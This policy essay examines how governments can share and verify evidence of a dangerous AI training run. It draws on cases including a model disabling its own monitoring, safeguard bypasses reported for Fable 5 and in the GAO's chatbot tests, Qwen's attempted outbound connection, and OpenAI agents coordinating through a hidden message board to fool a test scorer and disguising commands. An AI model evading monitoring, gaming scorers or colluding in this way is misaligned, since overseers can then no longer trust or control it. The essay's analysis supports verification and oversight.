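Different people in the allied country also need different things. Two or three specialists at its AI security institute could read the log and advise the minister, who needs only the summary and the specialists' opinion of it. The data centre's managers need a lawful order to suspend the chips. They should probably learn nothing about the source, because Kestrel's developer is their customer.

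### Originator control in practice

Some of the evidence may belong to another government. Under originator control, a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the consent of the service that supplied it. If a friendly service reported a conversation with one of Kestrel's engineers, the warning government would have to ask that service before telling the ally. It might have to ask again for each further recipient and for any public statement.

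The rule makes services more willing to share, since they keep some control over what happens to their secrets. A British case showed how seriously governments take the rule. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs on what American officials had told MI5, the domestic security service, about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, had argued that publication would make Washington less willing to share intelligence. An American judge had already made similar facts public, which weakened his argument. In 2013 Parliament nevertheless limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

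Originator control can also hide a weakness in the evidence. The ally may receive the same engineer's story from two governments, neither of which is allowed to name the service that supplied it, and the story would then look like two independent reports. The ally can ask both governments to check with the originator whether the reports share a source. The originator can answer that without identifying anyone.

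The originator can get round some of these restrictions by sharing a sanitised version, which keeps the substance but removes details that reveal how the originator knows it. American agencies often put this version below a "tear line" in a report, so that recipients can pass on that part alone. The original report on Kestrel might name the engineer, the messaging system and the day of the test. The sanitised version could read: "In a recent internal test, the model switched off activity-recording software in 3 of 40 trials. This information comes from one log."

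An editor who cared only about protecting the source would probably have written "in some trials" and dropped the second sentence. That version would be safer, but the ally could no longer judge how strong the evidence was. The number of independent sources should be one of the last details to remove, because the Americans who relied on Curveball did not know enough about where his story came from. The originator should also say what kind of material it has cut. If an ally knows an engineer's explanation is missing, it can ask whether that explanation was innocent.

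### International bodies that can keep a secret

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines how states decide whether to reveal intelligence. A state that discovers another breaking the rules often wants to expose it but fears losing the source. If an international organisation can protect secrets, the state can give it the intelligence instead of publishing it or staying silent. The organisation studies the intelligence in private, acts on it, and shares its own conclusions with other governments.

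Their main evidence came from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. They collected data on the intelligence states had disclosed to the agency and compared it with the record of nuclear proliferation. After the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The effect of better secrecy is hard to isolate, because the change came in the early 1990s, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the end of the Cold War also affected governments' behaviour. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) also applied the argument to trade disputes, foreign investment and war crimes. In trade and investment, the secrets are often commercial, as an AI developer's training data would be.

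An early example came in February 1993, when Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, showed its governing board American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images helped persuade the board to call on North Korea to let inspectors in. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A similar body for AI could read Kestrel's log and tell the ally that it appeared authentic, without circulating the log. That would be especially useful if the ally distrusted the warning government's motives more than its technical skill. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that such an arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence. A country with many intercepts could direct the body towards its competitors' training runs and keep quiet about its own. The body would also need vetted staff and secure rooms before an emergency,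 because nobody could arrange them in the five days the ally has for Kestrel.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American order of 12 June 2026 shows what can happen when a government acts on an AI danger and explains very little. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

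On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects the press accounts. It was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests, although one unnamed source said the government had wanted Amazon's opinion of the model. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault.

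Officials then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. He argued that Amazon had found only a narrow way around the safeguards. According to a person familiar with the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously told it of any threat to national security. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had issued the order. It applied to non-citizens inside the United States as well as people abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

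#### What the government disclosed

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analysed the government's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreign nationals of every country. It did not say which uses it had in mind.

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The company understood the method to be essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it disputed that such a narrow finding justified withdrawing the model.

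The government described the episode very differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. If so, Anthropic had more warning than its side suggested, though it may still have seen little evidence.

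Nolan also notes a more alarming explanation for the order. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Evidence of such use would have made the order easier to understand, but allies had no way to check an anonymous suspicion.

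Members of the US Congress knew little more. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to justify the restrictions, and Duncan (2026) reported that the administration had still given no official explanation.

#### Testing the claim afterwards

Anthropic's account of 30 June gave details that the original order lacked. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an openly available Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code.

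These results are strong evidence that the reported technique revealed no special ability, but weaker evidence that the government had nothing to worry about. Anthropic chose the tests, and officials may have feared that a narrow bypass would lead attackers to a broader one. The company also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That assessment would be more useful to allies if CAISI had published it with its test results.

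Washington could have shared much of this without helping an attacker. A table showing which vulnerabilities Fable 5 found, and which other models could also find them, would have shown what Fable 5 added without including the prompts. Anthropic described the flaws it reviewed at the time as minor and already known, so listing them probably carried little risk.

#### Allies ask for access

Britain was better placed than most allies to judge the claim. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The Americans could have sent AISI Amazon's technique and asked for a second opinion.

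Instead, Britain spent the following weekend asking for its access back. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to Donald Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some at American companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. They said the order made it harder for defenders to find and fix flaws.

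The European Union also negotiated with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) leaves it unclear how much access the EU had lost, because it describes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, both as still discussing access to Mythos and as one of the bodies the order cut off. At the G7 summit in France, leaders considered letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reported that these partners could be countries or companies. French president Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) noted that the Americans had made no commitment by 22 June.

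European politicians mostly treated the order as proof that they depended too much on the United States. Rennolds collected several of their responses in *'Wake-up call'*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said that the continent could not settle for being a market for technology that others controlled. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, thought the order was an inevitable result of AI's military importance and criticised Britain for emphasising safety over opportunity. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders just wanted Fable 5 back. None of them discussed whether Amazon's technique was dangerous, and the US government had given them little information about it.

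Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order against Anthropic to that episode. He recalls that President Barack Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified a large amount of material and accepted an independent review, but the distrust lasted. He thinks the order against Anthropic similarly "brands allies as adversaries". His comparison suggests that explaining a decision beforehand works better than explaining it afterwards, although the Snowden affair concerned spying on foreigners and was a much larger shock.

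#### The lifting of the order

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also rejected harmless requests for help with code more often.

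Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the department, especially about access by foreign nationals. The new filter did not distinguish Canadian users from American ones, so it did not resolve any concern about foreign access. But if the department was concerned only about the bypass, a ban based on nationality was an odd remedy.

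Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and its reports on malicious use before publication. This should improve the evidence Washington has for its next warning, but allies would still depend on what Washington shared. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared emergency.

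The order may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress told Fortune that AI laboratories might become less open with the government. Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown within two days, and other companies will remember this when they find a fault in a partner's model. A government that wants to warn its allies and keep receiving such reports should explain to companies how it will use them.

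#### Why the order is an imperfect test

The United States restricted its allies' access and did not ask them to act, so they never had to decide whether to believe the claim, spend money on it or confront another country over it. Their complaints therefore do not show that they would have refused a request to stop a dangerous training run. Some might have helped if the United States had shown them Amazon's report first.

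The order also applied to finished models that customers were already using, so they felt the loss at once. Suspending Kestrel's chips would mainly hurt a developer in a third country and the data centre that rents to it. The June episode is better evidence for the narrower point that a government that gives its partners only a conclusion leaves them to guess its reasons. Many partners attributed the June order to power or politics.

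### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, ten days after the order, the United States agreed on a public warning with four of the countries it had just cut off. These were Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NDTV noted that it named no company or model.

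This was disclosure at the first level, in which the agencies gave a conclusion and some advice but no test results or degree of confidence. That was probably enough for their purpose. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* lists the advice, which was to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. Most organisations would benefit from these steps even if AI made no further progress, so they need little evidence before acting.

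Naming nobody also spared the agencies several of the disputes that followed the June order. They did not have to reveal who had tested a model, and no developer could object that a competitor's model was just as dangerous. But the statement was too imprecise for an official to tell which model to restrict or what result would prove the agencies wrong. It would support a request to improve a hospital's computer security, but not one to suspend 24,000 chips.

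Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the statement a "shared position". An ally cannot tell from the five signatures whether the agencies had independent evidence, and would need to know that before acting on a specific claim about Kestrel.

A joint statement could still make it easier to request something more specific later. If the warning government and its allies had already agreed in public that a model able to disable its own monitoring was a serious danger, they would only have to settle whether Kestrel was such a model, which they could do in private by examining the log together.

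### Publishing the findings but not the method

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, chose a middle course in a report on the chatbots Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk (2026) describes the report, which the GAO dated 16 October and released on 18 November. In spring 2026, investigators covertly tried to get the chatbots to help plan attacks. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid.

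All four refused some requests, and their safeguards also removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each within 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to write plans, then consulted experts and checked what they safely could. The GAO judged the plans largely viable, though it said the success of a real attack would also depend on other circumstances.

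The GAO published these findings but withheld the prompts and methods that had defeated the safeguards, and it did not say which chatbot gave which answer. An attacker therefore could not use the report as instructions or to identify the most helpful chatbot. A member of Congress could still learn that the problem affected four leading services, and did not need the prompts to decide whether to hold a hearing.

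The companies' objections show what readers lost. Anthropic said that the tests covered only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. The GAO agreed. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and asked where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

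OpenAI's question matters because the investigators contributed their own knowledge. If the chatbots supplied only facts that were easy to find elsewhere, the danger would be smaller than it appears from the finished plan. Settling this requires the transcripts, which independent specialists could read under a duty of secrecy before publishing an estimate of how much the chatbots added.

A common scale might also help when a government cannot release a method. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily it can be discovered. A government could send an ally the four scores and withhold the prompts. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first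 criterion. Sacks, who spoke of a cyber weapon, would presumably have scored it higher, but both sides would at least have known where they disagreed.

The GAO's approach suits Kestrel's log fairly well. The warning government could publish the number of trials and the type of behaviour, withhold any working attack commands, and let the ally's specialists see the rest. Unlike the GAO, it would have to name the model, because its request concerns one developer's chips.

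### Channels and delay

Even a well-prepared summary is of little use if it arrives late. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached on 18 June 2026, and Australia received the report 84 days later, on 10 September. Kestrel has 42 days of training left, so a warning that slow would arrive six weeks after the model was finished.

Such a delay can build up while somebody notices the incident, works out whose system it affected, gets permission to disclose it, and finds the right person to tell. The first two steps may be unavoidable. Governments can shorten the others by agreeing beforehand on a contact who is available at night, the facts a first notice must contain, and a deadline for sending it. A first notice about an intrusion needs to say little more than when it happened, which system it affected, and what the victim should do to protect that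 system, and the full explanation can follow.

The warning government could plan its disclosures about Kestrel in the same way. On the first day, it could give the ally the reasoned summary and ask for the data centre's records to be preserved. Meanwhile, originators could clear the selected log entries so that they reached the ally's specialists by the second or third day. If the government waited until every document was ready, the ally might have too little time to assess them before its deadline.

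Contact with the developer's home state is more delicate. The September 2026 US-China agreement to share information on AI dangers included a channel for AI incidents. If Kestrel's developer were Chinese and the United States were the government giving the warning, the United States could use that channel to ask about the recording software. China could question the engineers and inspect all 36,000 chips at the developer's site, which no ally could do.

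The United States could also warn the developer, which might then repair the fault, or might copy the weights elsewhere and look for the leak. The safest message would describe the danger and omit the log: "We are concerned that a model now in training may disable its own monitoring. Please check." Even that could endanger the source if very few people knew about the test. The United States should therefore send it only after the ally has secured the data centre's records, and preferably after moving any human source out of danger.

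A channel also needs someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would give both sides practice and some record of whether earlier messages were true. Without them, the first message about a dangerous model might go to an official who had no reason to believe it and no authority to stop a training run.

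## Letting allies check the evidence themselves

An ally that doubts the warning about Kestrel can check it in four main ways. It can rerun the decisive test, send its own specialists, ask a trusted third party to read the logs, or verify the computing records. Rerunning the test might take two days, while verifying the records could take months. All four need some cooperation from the host, meaning whoever holds the model or the records. The host could be the government that issued the warning, the developer, or the developer's home state, and any of them might try to deceive the ally.

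### Rerunning the test under supervision

Under supervised access, the model stays on the host's computers and the ally's testers send it tasks over a secure link or from a room on the host's premises. The host first sets aside the week-nine checkpoint and computes its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in the file. The two sides agree on the test conditions and scoring rules. The testers then run the trials, save the model's actions and reasoning, and compare the results with the original log.

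Two days is realistic only if the host already has enough chips to run the model and the ally has written its test software. The testers also need a version of the model without filters, which could block the behaviour they are looking for. OpenAI met most of these needs when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, supplying the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. An ally could accept that rule for a public statement, but its testers must be free to tell their own ministers everything they find.

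Forty trials may be too few. If Kestrel switches off its recorder 7.5 per cent of the time, as the original result of 3 in 40 suggests, forty new trials would miss the behaviour only about 4 per cent of the time. But that result also fits a true rate of 2 per cent, and forty trials would then miss the behaviour 45 per cent of the time. At that rate, the ally would need about 150 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

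A dishonest host could connect the testers to a different or retrained model. It could also recognise the agreed tasks and alter the answers, which the ally can make harder by adding tasks that the host has not seen. The hash helps only if the ally's staff can watch the host load the file.

Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside chips, could eventually reduce the need for monitoring. They run only code that both sides have approved and hide the weights from the testers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected basic versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state.

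### Cohere's accusation against Qwen

If a developer has published the weights, an ally can rerun a test without anyone's permission. A dispute in October 2026 gives some idea of how much that can settle. The Canadian company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the model first examined the computer hosting it, then tried to upload a test file to one of Alibaba's cloud servers in Beijing, although its own reasoning had indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

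Cohere published its account on 26 October, three days after the test. According to The Vanguard USA, it offered two explanations, a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for "calling home", and said nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right. Outside researchers mostly thought the behaviour was accidental. Developers train such models in thousands of practice environments, and if many of Alibaba's environments saved files to the company's servers, the model could have learned to do the same.

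Critics also objected to how Cohere had looked for the cause, which was to give the model the beginning of a network command and let it finish. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* compares this to autocomplete, since Qwen had seen thousands of such commands in training and would naturally fill in web addresses, including some of Alibaba's. The experiment therefore could not show how often Qwen would start such a command itself. Cohere replied that in the original attempt, the model had not been given the beginning of the command.

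After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the raw traces, which are step-by-step records of what the model did, and a script for reproducing the behaviour. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* describes one sceptic who studied them. The sceptic was convinced that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation that Alibaba had built a back door or that the model had deliberately hidden its intentions. Kestrel's log has the same limit, because outsiders could confirm that the model switched off its recorder and still disagree about why.

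Cohere had an interest in the result because it sells its own models to governments and competes with free ones such as Qwen. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that Cohere made its accusation a week after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. News reports identified Cohere as a rival, but nobody appears to have measured how much the rivalry reduced belief in its claim. The published criticism was mainly about Cohere's method.

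Once other developers could run the script, they could check for themselves whether Qwen produced the addresses, so Cohere's motive mattered less on that question. It still mattered when judging why Cohere had chosen to publicise that behaviour. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang helped his case by admitting that the company had seen odd behaviour in its own models too. The government issuing the warning could help its own case in the same way by releasing its domestic models' results alongside Kestrel's.

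Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester who watched 10,000 actions would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts, and would need to watch about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A failed replication therefore means little unless the testers say how many actions they checked.

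### Sending the ally's own specialists

Remote testers see only what the model does in the tests they run. If the ally sends two or three people from its AI security institute to the host's site, they can also read the records of earlier tests, including those the warning government left out of its dossier. They can watch the host load the checkpoint, question the people who ran the original trials, and ask for a new test when an answer doesn't make sense.

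Such a visit might take three to five days if the specialists already have security clearances and the two governments have agreed on what the team may see and report. If lawyers had to negotiate those terms from the beginning, the ally's deadline would probably pass before they finished.

The team should also bring analysis software that it has tested on dangerous material. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading models from other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to use GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model. An ally's specialists could lose a day of a four-day visit if their software blocked them in the same way.

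A dishonest host would probably try to control the visit instead of forging everything. It could offer well-rehearsed engineers, hand over only convenient documents, and delay further requests until the team had to leave. The specialists can resist this by waiting until they arrive to pick trial numbers at random from the complete test log and names from the staff list, which would leave the host little time to prepare.

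Even a cooperative company limits what visitors can learn from its staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that of the four outside groups OpenAI admitted in November, only two seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. Having to ask might be tolerable in a project lasting months, but not in a four-day visit.

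### Third-party review and the Hugging Face logs

If the ally distrusts the warning government, or the host will not admit another state's officials, both sides could accept a review by a third party, as governments relied on international chemical weapons inspectors after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018. They would agree on the questions, and the host would give the reviewers the logs. The reviewers would check that the logs were complete, study them, and let the host remove secrets from the report before the ally received it.

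The best recent example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators on 29 July, and the investigators published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

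The review also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer into passing them.

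#### The investigators' access

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could study the logs only in the offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

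OpenAI first offered one two-day visit. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, and that they discovered how elaborately the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If an ally's reviewers saw only a two-day selection, they could reach a confident but incomplete conclusion even if no one lied to them.

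The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They judged that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. An ally could check Kestrel's logs in a similar way, by picking random entries from its own data centre's network records and looking for matches in the developer's log.

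#### Questions the investigators could not settle

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, so the investigators could not run it to test how it would behave in other circumstances. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised as different ones, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later.

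The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and select passages, although Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often accepted the agents' justifications too readily. The investigators did not catch it lying, but METR admitted that they might not have noticed. A reviewer of Kestrel's logs should use models from at least two developers, none of which competes with Kestrel's developer, and check a random sample by hand.

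The agreed questions did not cover how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, how good the company's safeguards were, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. The day before METR agreed to those questions, it had argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine training data.

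OpenAI could also remove anything confidential from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had over a hundred. METR said these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. But it acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An ally should appoint reviewers who do not depend on the host for future access.

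A host could deceive the reviewers by setting narrow questions, withholding logs or not letting anyone run the model. Third-party review is also too slow for the ally's five-day deadline. It could fit into the thirty-day suspension, since METR took four weeks from agreement to publication, but only if the reviewers had secure rooms, computing power and a contract ready on the first day.

### Verifying the training run itself

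None of these checks proves that the checkpoint came from Kestrel's training run, or that the developer has declared all its computing. Proving those things requires verifying the computing records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector must confirm both that the declared work happened as described and that no undeclared work is under way on known or hidden chips.

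**Locating the chips.** Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, record their serial numbers and install cameras to check that none leaves. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so a host that extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

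**Tamper-evident logs.** Each entry in a tamper-evident log contains the hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. The developer can send the latest hash to an outsider every day, so that no one can change earlier entries unnoticed. This does not guarantee that an entry was true when it was recorded. When OpenAI's agents disguised commands, for example, such a log would have preserved the disguised versions.

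An inspector can check a developer's training record by recomputing samples of it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, so the inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stage with the same code and data, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. The developer must commit to the full record before the inspector chooses the samples.

Suppose Kestrel's developer saved a checkpoint every hour for nine weeks, creating 1,512 one-hour stages. If it had faked a tenth of them, rerunning 30 at random would expose at least one fake about 96 per cent of the time. However, each stage used 60,000 chips for an hour. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 75 days to repeat 30 stages, and Kestrel will be finished in 42 days. To get an answer in two days, the inspector would need 37,500 chips that both sides trusted. Recomputing is more practical if the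 developer saves checkpoints every few minutes, but it must start saving them that often long before any emergency.

**Classifying workloads.** An inspector could try to identify training from power use and network traffic without looking at the code, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state disguised its work. They are more hopeful about making large-scale training impractical. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections with each other but a slow connection to everything else, so they can run a finished chatbot but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. As a milder alternative to suspension, the ally might offer to divide its 24,000 chips into about 190 such groups, which the developer could still use to serve customers.

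**Attestation.** An attestation is a signed record of what a chip or computer ran, and an outsider can check the signature. It could confirm that a particular program produced a particular checkpoint, without revealing either. But the record is reliable only if the chip is secure, and a manufacturer could build in a hidden weakness, or a host with physical control of the chip could find one.

An inspector could combine these methods to account for the time each chip was available. The ally's data centre provided about 36 million chip-hours in nine weeks. If the records explained 95 per cent of them, the rest would equal three days' work by the entire site. The inspector would have to decide whether that was enough to hide anything important.

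### What works now and what will take years

The main studies of AI verification agree that methods based on people and physical access are much closer to use than methods based on special hardware.

| Method | Ready now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Counting chips and installing cameras | A reliable way to find hidden sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Programmes that need little preparation | Good evidence of how often they would expose a violation |
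| Recomputing samples | The basic procedure | A trusted cluster, and tests for data designed to fool the check |
| Classifying workloads | Parts for limiting connections, with minor changes | Methods that a determined state could not fool |
| Devices attached to chips | Early designs | Finished devices that both sides have vetted |
| Attestation by chips | Basic security features on some chips | Chips and suppliers that rival states can trust |

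Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware methods until these have been researched and tested much more. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion, but stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In November 2024, they thought that if somebody did the work, at least one kind of attached device could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

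*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. It rates rules for computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after those five years. It rates agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable by then.

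This sounds more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart, who think many agreements could be verified very soon, partly because the two reports assume different levels of access. Harack and colleagues deliberately consider states that use AI for military and intelligence work and will not let foreigners see it, while Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for inspections. Their optimism is reasonable for the ally's own 24,000 chips, to which it has full physical access, but the Oxford report's caution applies to the other 36,000, which the ally cannot access.

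### Access that also reveals secrets

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also expose the other's weaknesses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI. The problem is worst when outsiders cannot see enough from a distance and the same building houses both permitted and prohibited work. A missile silo is fairly easy to recognise from above, but a data centre might be training a dangerous model, serving a chatbot and helping an intelligence agency in the same week.

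An inspector confirming what the chips were doing might ask about their number, connections and software. The answers would also show how quickly the host country could start a large project and where its computing was weakest. Daley expects a loop in which the host restricts access because it fears spying, the inspector is left with more doubt, and politicians who oppose an agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis tools may not help, since they can also extract more secrets from the same data.

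Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each side could accept, rather than the results of scientific calculation.

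Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The inspection system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspector collected and kept. For Kestrel, the question could be how many times the model switched off its recorder in 150 trials. A competitor could learn almost nothing from that number about how to train a model. It could learn much more from fifteen weeks of daily reports on the number of chips in use, which would show every breakdown, restart and change of pace.

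Filterability therefore suits a single emergency test better than permanent monitoring. A serious drawback is that the less the ally sees, the more it depends on whoever runs the filter, and a host could return a false number as easily as a true one. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would work across a whole system against a hostile state.

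The Oxford report proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could run sensitive calculations and release only the results. This would address the problem of who controls the filter. It could also provide the trusted chips for recomputing samples. But nobody could build one during Kestrel's last six weeks, and a rival state would have to trust it enough to send its model there.

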